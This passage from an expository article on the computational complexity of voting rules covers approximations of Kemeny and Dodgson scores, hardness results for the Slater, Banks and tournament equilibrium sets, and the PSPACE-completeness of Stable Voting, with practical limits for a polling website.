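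In practice, the errors are much smaller than these factors suggest. Phung and Hamel also tested a method without fixed pairs on random elections with 50 candidates and p = 0.526. The method settles as many pairs as possible, cuts large blocks into pieces of at most 16 candidates where the number of victories changes, and solves each piece exactly. With 20 voters, it found a Kemeny ranking in all 100 elections. With four voters, it found one in 41 of 100, and the average total was 1.9% above the minimum. Without settling pairs first, it found a Kemeny ranking in 50 elections with 20 voters and 11 with four.

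### Dodgson scores within a logarithmic factor

Dodgson scores are harder to approximate. The greedy algorithm of Caragiannis and colleagues repeatedly moves the candidate up a ballot, choosing the move that uses the fewest places per needed vote gained. This count includes any places the candidate has already moved up on that ballot.

In their example, there are three voters, and a candidate needs two more votes against B and one against C. The algorithm first moves the candidate up two places on the first ballot to pass C, because this gains a needed vote in the fewest places. It then passes B by moving the candidate up three places on the second ballot and four on the third, for a total of nine. The true score is eight, because moving up five places on the third ballot passes both B and C, and moving up three on the second passes B again.

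The greedy total is never more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m − 1) times the true score. Suppose a move in the best solution raises the candidate k places and gains s needed votes. While the candidate still needs all s votes, this move is available at k/s places per vote, so the greedy algorithm uses no more than that for the first of them. It uses at most k/(s − 1) places for the next vote, and so on up to k for the last. These add up to at most k times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s, and s is at most m − 1. The factor is about 1.8 for four candidates, 2.8 for ten and 5.2 for a hundred.

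The same factor applies to a method that solves the integer programme without requiring whole numbers and multiplies the result by this sum. The multiplication doesn't affect who wins, since the sum is the same for every candidate.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the Dodgson score within a factor below about half the natural logarithm of m, the number of candidates, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. Their proof starts from the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Each set becomes a ballot with its items at the top, then a long row of other candidates, then the target candidate. The target has to pass the whole row to reach any items, so its score is roughly the number of sets needed times the length of the row. Approximating the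 number of sets within a factor much below the natural logarithm of the number of items is known to be hard. The extra candidates make m grow roughly as the square of the number of items, so the logarithm of the number of items is about half the logarithm of m.

A good approximation of the scores can also give a very poor ranking. It is NP-hard to tell whether a candidate is a Dodgson winner or among roughly the last 6√m candidates, or about the last 600 of 10,000. The proof uses elections in which a huge group of candidates have almost identical scores, and the score of the candidate in question is either just below all of theirs or just above. A tiny error in that score can therefore move the candidate from first place to near the bottom.

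A candidate's score under Young's rule can be defined as the largest number of voters who can be kept so that the candidate is a Condorcet winner. Deciding whether any nonempty group of voters meets this condition is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no fast method can reliably distinguish a score of zero from a large one, and the score cannot be approximated efficiently within any factor. If the score is instead the number of voters removed, it is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, where n is the total number of voters and therefore the most that can be removed.

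Under Dodgson's rule, swaps can only help the candidate, so a greedy algorithm can keep adding them until the candidate wins. Under Young's rule, removing another voter can undo earlier gains.

### Is an approximation an acceptable voting rule?

Caragiannis and colleagues argue that an approximation of a voting rule is a different voting rule, to be judged by its own properties. Both of their methods are Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner needs no moves and gets a score of zero. They also argue that the score matters in itself, because if a good winner is one who is close to being a Condorcet winner, a candidate with a nearly minimal score is a nearly ideal choice.

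Moving a candidate up on some ballots can worsen its score under the greedy algorithm, but never under the linear-programming method. In an example with six voters, four of them move a candidate up two places, and its greedy score worsens from 7 to 10, although its true score stays at 7.

An approximation that fixes the defects of Dodgson's rule must depart further from its scores. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, the approximation factor is at least of order m log m if copying every ballot never changes the winner, and at least of order nm if the winner always comes from the top cycle. Someone who wants these properties would do better to choose a rule such as Schulze's than to approximate Dodgson's.

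The argument is more convincing when a group adopts the approximation as its rule before the vote. If its statutes call for Kemeny's rule and the returning officer runs an approximation, a small error may change who takes office. In the test election, A>B>C>D has a total distance only 3.6% above the minimum, but it puts A first instead of D. Such an error matters less for a search engine, which needs a sensible order of thousands of pages, than for an election with one seat. With randomised methods such as pivot sorting, a second run may also elect somebody else unless the officials fix the random choices in advance.

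### A shortcut that shows when it is certain

Christopher Homan and Lane Hemaspaandra's greedy algorithm for Dodgson's rule gives either the exact score, marked as certain, or a guess, marked as doubtful. For each rival Y, it checks whether enough ballots have Y directly above the candidate X to supply the extra votes X needs against Y. If so for every rival, X can gain each needed vote with one swap, and the score is the total number of votes X needs.

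In the 43-voter election from the section on Dodgson's rule, A needs three votes against C, and C is directly above A on 15 ballots, so A's score is certainly 3. C needs only two votes against B, but B is never directly above C, so the algorithm marks C's score as doubtful. C's true score is 4, and counting only the needed votes would elect C instead of A.

Doubtful cases are rare if the voters far outnumber the candidates and every ranking is equally likely. With n voters and m candidates, a rival Y is directly above candidate X on about n/m ballots, while X typically falls short of half the votes against Y by no more than about √n/2. With 10 candidates and 10,000 voters, Y is directly above X on about 1,000 ballots, and X needs to move past Y on around 50 of them.

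Homan and Hemaspaandra proved that the chance of even one doubtful score in the election is less than

2(m² − m)·e^(−n/(8m²)).

X certainly has enough suitable ballots against Y if X falls short of half by at most n/(4m) votes and at least 3n/(4m) ballots have Y directly above X. By the standard inequality also used to choose the size of a random sample, each condition fails with probability at most e^(−n/(8m²)). The bound adds these probabilities over both conditions for all m² − m ordered pairs of candidates.

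With 10 candidates and 10,000 voters, the bound on the shortcut's chance of failure is about one in 1,500. With 100 candidates, it takes about 1.2 million voters to bring the bound down to 1%. With 100 candidates and 100 voters, the bound is uninformative. Caragiannis and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee before an election that the shortcut will work, and that it is of little use when there are many options and few voters, as when a group of investors chooses a company.

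The calculation also assumes random ballots. In real elections, a candidate may trail by a fixed share of the electorate rather than by a few votes, and supporters of one party may always rank the same candidates between two rivals. The marks are still reliable in either case because they depend only on the ballots, but more of them may be doubtful.

An algorithm can sometimes find the winner without knowing every candidate's exact score. The number of votes a candidate needs is a lower bound on its score, so an algorithm can ignore any candidate whose lower bound exceeds another candidate's certain score. In the test election, the algorithm's score for C is uncertain because A is never directly above C, but C needs at least four swaps and B certainly needs only two. In the 43-voter election, B needs at least 8 votes and D at least 24, both more than A's certain score of 3, so the solver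 has to compute only C's score.

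## Does Condorcet consistency itself make a rule hard to compute?

Condorcet consistency does not itself make a rule hard to compute, since Copeland's rule, maximin, Schulze's rule, Split Cycle and Black's rule are all Condorcet-consistent and take polynomial time. The only work that consistency requires of every rule is counting. With two candidates, a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect the one with more votes, so computing its winner is at least as hard as comparing two counts. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*, turn this into a formal lower bound for all Condorcet-consistent rules, but the bound is far below the limit of polynomial time. The hardness of Dodgson's, Young's and Kemeny's rules must therefore come from something else.

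### Three conditions that together force hardness

Bartholdi and colleagues drew a general conclusion from their hardness proof for Kemeny's rule. It concerns rules that return rankings, and the first three of its five premises are the conditions in Young and Levenglick's theorem:

1. The rule is neutral.
2. It satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings.
3. It satisfies the Condorcet condition, so no candidate beats the one ranked directly above.
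4. Only Kemeny's rule has these three properties.
5. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

It follows that every ranking rule with the three properties is NP-hard. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded that "this corollary is not entirely satisfying", since it covers only one rule. But it does show that a group that wants an easy rule has to give up at least one of the three properties, and giving up any one of them is enough.

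Without the Condorcet condition, a group can rank the candidates by Borda points and accept every ordering of tied candidates. This rule is neutral, and it satisfies reinforcement because Borda points add across districts.

A group that does not require reinforcement can use Tideman's original version of ranked pairs. In the eleven-voter test election, it returns D>A>B>C, C>D>A>B and B>C>D>A, and in all three each candidate beats the one ranked just below. This always holds when no pair ties, because when a majority prefers Y to X, ranked pairs puts X above Y only if a chain of victories leads down the ranking from X to Y, so at least one other candidate is ranked between them. Finding one such ranking is easy, but finding every possible winner is not.

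If the rule need not be neutral, a group can fix an order for all pairs of candidates before the vote. It then goes through the pairs in that order and locks in each majority, whatever its margin, unless that would complete a cycle. Checking each pair for a cycle takes little time. The rule satisfies the Condorcet condition for the same reason as ranked pairs. It also satisfies reinforcement. Each ranking can be scored by listing the margins in the fixed order, with a plus where the ranking follows the majority and a minus where it does not. The rule picks the ranking with the highest first number, breaking ties by the second number, and so on. Combining two districts adds these numbers, so a ranking that comes first in both also comes first overall.

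The drawback is that the winner can depend on the order of the list. In the test election, the alphabetical list AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD gives D>A>B>C, but the list BD, CD, AB, AC, AD, BC gives A>B>C>D.

The argument also does not apply to a group that only needs a winner, because no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies reinforcement for winners, however long it takes to compute. It does not apply either if the group only requires that a Condorcet winner be ranked first, which is a weaker condition than the third premise.

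### Lower bounds for whole classes of rules

To get results that cover more than one rule, Brandt and colleagues considered sets of candidates that depend only on the majority graph. For a given set, they worked out how hard it must be to compute any rule that always elects someone from it.

The Schwartz set contains the members of every minimal group that no outsider beats. Schulze's rule and ranked pairs always choose from it. A stable set is a group in which no member beats another and every outsider loses to at least one member. The next two parts explain the Slater and Banks sets, which are also in the table.

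| The rule always elects a member of | Lower bound for any such rule |
|---|---|
| The Copeland winners or the top cycle | Counting votes |
| The Schwartz set, with a fixed order for breaking ties | Following paths through a graph |
| A stable set, if there is one | NP-hard |
| The Banks set | Nothing beyond polynomial time |
| The Slater set | Theta-2-p-hard |

The second bound means that running such a rule probably takes more memory than keeping track of a few candidates at a time. Such a rule can still have a fast algorithm, as Schulze's rule does.

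The third bound covers a class of rules that are all Condorcet-consistent, because when there is a Condorcet winner, the only stable set contains just that candidate. The proof builds an election from a logic puzzle like the one used for ranked pairs. Each variable x gets four candidates in a cycle, standing in order for "x", "not x", "x" and "not x". Two neighbours in the cycle cannot both be in a stable set, and a member of the set must beat each candidate left out, so the set contains either both copies of "x" or both copies of "not x". Each clause gets three candidates in a cycle, all of whom lose to every candidate whose statement satisfies the clause. A cycle of three has no stable set by itself, so a stable set for the whole election must include at least one candidate who beats all three. A stable set therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

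A rule that always picks a member of a stable set would let us solve the puzzle one variable at a time. We would set a variable as the winner indicates, remove that variable and the clauses this satisfies, and run the rule again.

The construction leaves many pairs tied. If no pair ties, a stable set exists only when there is a Condorcet winner, and the problem becomes easy.

### Slater's rule

Slater's rule, the version of Kemeny's rule that ignores the size of majorities, elects A in the test election. The Slater set consists of the candidates at the top of the rankings that override the fewest majorities.

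Brandt and colleagues derived the bound in the table from an earlier result for majority graphs with ties, and noted that nobody knew whether Slater's rule was as hard without ties. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, proved that it is. The proof starts from a Theta-2-p-complete problem. Given a formula that is true when all its variables are false, the problem is to decide whether some solution with as many true variables as possible makes a particular variable x true.

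As in Conitzer's earlier proof, six blocks of candidates represent each variable, and the order of the last three gives its value. Lampis adds two candidates to one block of every variable, so that setting a variable to true gives a slightly better ranking than setting it to false. The same block for x gets a third extra candidate. Making x true then improves the ranking more than making any other single variable true, but less than making two others true. The best rankings therefore have as many true variables as possible, with x among them if that does not lower the total.

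### The Banks set

A candidate X belongs to the Banks set if X heads a chain in which everyone beats everyone below them and no candidate outside the chain beats everyone in it. In the test election, A is in the set because it heads the chain A>B>C, and D, the only other candidate, does not beat B. B and D are also in the set because they head the chains B>C>D and D>A. C is not in the set because it beats only D, and B beats both C and D.

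Finding one member of the Banks set is easy. The procedure starts a chain with any candidate and repeatedly adds on top a candidate who beats everyone already in the chain, until no such candidate remains. The candidate at the top is then in the Banks set. For example, a chain that starts with C might add B, then A, and end there, so A is in the Banks set. With m candidates, the chain can grow at most m − 1 times.

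Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2003 that deciding whether a candidate X is in the Banks set is NP-complete. X is in the set if there is a chain of candidates it beats such that everyone who beats X loses to some member of the chain. A chain is a list in which each candidate beats all those after it. Anyone can check a proposed chain quickly, but there may be a huge number of possible chains. Bachmeier and colleagues showed that the problem is hard even with five voters.

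A group could therefore use the easy procedure as a Condorcet-consistent rule, but the result would depend on the starting candidate and the order of the additions. As with ranked pairs, treating all candidates alike means accepting every possible winner, and the set of all such winners is hard to compute.

### The tournament equilibrium set

The political scientist Thomas Schwartz proposed the tournament equilibrium set in 1990. It is meant to count a defeat only if it comes from a serious challenger. The serious challengers to X are the candidates who win when the same rule is applied only to those who beat X. A group of candidates is retentive if it contains all the serious challengers to each of its members. The rule elects every member of each retentive group that has no smaller retentive group inside it.

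In the test election, only D beats A, so D is A's only serious challenger. Only A beats B, so A is B's. A and B both beat C, but A beats B, so only A is a serious challenger to C. Likewise, only B is a serious challenger to D. A retentive group that contains A must therefore also contain D and B, and B's only serious challenger is A. The smallest retentive group is A, B and D, the same three candidates as in the Banks set.

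The definition is not circular because X is not among the candidates who beat X, so every step deals with a smaller election. Felix Brandt and three colleagues proved in 2008 that deciding whether a candidate belongs to the tournament equilibrium set is NP-hard, and Bachmeier and colleagues proved that this holds even with only seven voters. The exact complexity was unknown until November 2026, when Dickey and Terzoglou (2026) showed in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* that the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE.

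The proof starts from quantified formulas, such as "there is an x such that, for every y, x or y is true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. This problem resembles a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables to make the formula true and the other sets the "for every" variables to make it false.

Dickey and Terzoglou represent each variable by a few candidates, who are kept in the election to make the variable true and deleted to make it false. Each variable also adds six other candidates, including two called readers. The first reader loses to all the candidates built so far. The second reader loses to the same candidates except those for the variable, whom it beats. Working out the serious challengers to the two readers therefore evaluates the rest of the formula once with the variable true and once with it false. The other four candidates combine the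 two answers, so that one true answer is enough for "there is" and both must be true for "for every".

The election stays small because both answers come from the same candidates. A formula with 20 variables and 50 clauses has about a million assignments, but its election has only 518 candidates.

Finding one winner is easy in these hard elections. Dickey and Terzoglou proved that if some candidate loses to at most four others, a computer can find one member of the set in about m² steps. Every election with no ties and at most ten candidates has such a candidate, because the average number of defeats is at most 4.5. Whether one can always find a member in polynomial time is still open.

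AI did most of the research for this proof, according to the paper's methodology statement. ChatGPT mainly developed the reduction, and Claude mainly checked the proofs and helped with the writing and figures. Dickey and Terzoglou chose the direction, steered the models away from ideas unlikely to work, and revised the text.

### Stable Voting

The November proof grew out of an earlier one for Stable Voting, a rule that also uses the size of the margins. In *Stable Voting*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) started from the fact that a Condorcet winner A remains the Condorcet winner when a new candidate B enters, as long as A beats B. They wanted a rule that extends this property to elections without a Condorcet winner.

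The simpler version, Simple Stable Voting, works as follows when no two margins are equal:

1. If there is only one candidate, that candidate wins.
2. Otherwise, list every ordered pair of candidates X and Y by X's margin over Y, from the largest to the smallest. Negative margins come last.
3. Go down the list until X would win the election if Y dropped out. Elect X.

Stable Voting adds the condition that X must be a Split Cycle winner. If there is only one, it elects that candidate immediately. The two versions can pick different winners, but the smallest example has seven candidates.

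Both are Condorcet-consistent. If A is the Condorcet winner, A is still the Condorcet winner after any rival drops out, so no pair that removes a rival can elect anybody else. The pairs that remove A have negative margins and come after all of A's victories.

Four of the margins in the test election are equal, so an example by Dickey and colleagues shows the rule more clearly. Candidate a beats b by 6, b beats c by 5, c beats a by 4, and a beats d by 3. If d's contests with b and c are decided by margins smaller than 3, their results make no difference.

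| Pair | Margin | Who wins without the second candidate? | Does the pair decide the election? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 6 | c | No |
| b over c | 5 | a | No |
| c over a | 4 | b or d | No |
| a over d | 3 | a | Yes, a wins |

With three candidates in a cycle, the rule elects the one who loses by the least. For example, without d, a loses by 4, c by 5 and b by 6, so a wins.

Simple measures of strength do not predict the result in larger elections. Dickey and colleagues describe a 15-candidate election in which one candidate beats ten others but the winner beats only one.

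### Why removing candidates can evaluate a formula

Dickey and colleagues proved in July 2026 that the winner problem is PSPACE-complete for both versions. It is in PSPACE because each step removes a candidate, so a computer only has to store one list of successively smaller elections at a time.

The hardness proof again starts from a quantified formula. The election has two main candidates, C and D, and C wins exactly when the formula is true. Each variable x has a "true" candidate, a "false" candidate and a guard, and each clause has one candidate. Removing the "false" candidate sets x to true, and removing the "true" candidate sets it to false.

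C's and D's victories over the "true" and "false" candidates have the largest margins, which decrease in the order the variables appear in the formula. The rule therefore tries the values of the variables in that order. For a "there is" variable, C's two victories come before D's, so C wins if either value leads to a win for C. For a "for every" variable, D's come first, and C wins only if both values lead to a win for C.

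The formula "there is an x such that, for every y, x or y is true" gives an election with nine candidates. The first pair is C over "x is false". Removing "x is false" makes x true, and the rule then has to find the winner of the remaining election. In that smaller election, D's victories over the two candidates for y come before C's, but the clause "x or y" is true for either value of y, so D does not win in either case. C wins the smaller election and therefore the whole one.

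The guards prevent the rule from removing both values of a variable. If both are gone and the guard remains, a guard wins, so neither C nor D can benefit from the second removal. When every variable has a value, D wins if some clause candidate beats all the remaining "true" and "false" candidates, which means no chosen value satisfies the clause. Otherwise C wins.

The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if the winner is guaranteed to be either C or D. Unless NP equals PSPACE, there is also no general way to give voters short evidence that the announced winner is correct.

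### What this means for a website that uses the rule

Stablevoting.org runs public polls every day using Stable Voting. The standard method for finding the winner stores the result for each group of candidates it meets, so it never solves the same smaller election twice. The number of groups doubles with each additional candidate. Ten candidates have 1,024 groups, 25 have about 34 million, and 30 have more than a billion. This limits exact computation to about 25 to 30 candidates.

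Better programming raises the limit only slightly. Dickey and colleagues wrote a program that is 10 to 100 times faster than the standard software package on random elections, but it also can handle only about 30 candidates. If the work doubles with each candidate, a hundredfold speedup adds fewer than seven candidates.

Most polls are well below the limit, and many that exceed it are still easy. If there is a Condorcet winner, or only one Split Cycle winner, Stable Voting elects that candidate without recursion. The difficult polls have dozens of options and several Split Cycle winners, as can happen when anyone can add a proposal. Nobody has shown whether such polls are typically as hard as the worst case, and Dickey and colleagues leave the average difficulty as an open question. A site that allows long lists of options therefore needs a cap on their number or a fallback rule, and it should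 announce whichever it uses before voting starts.
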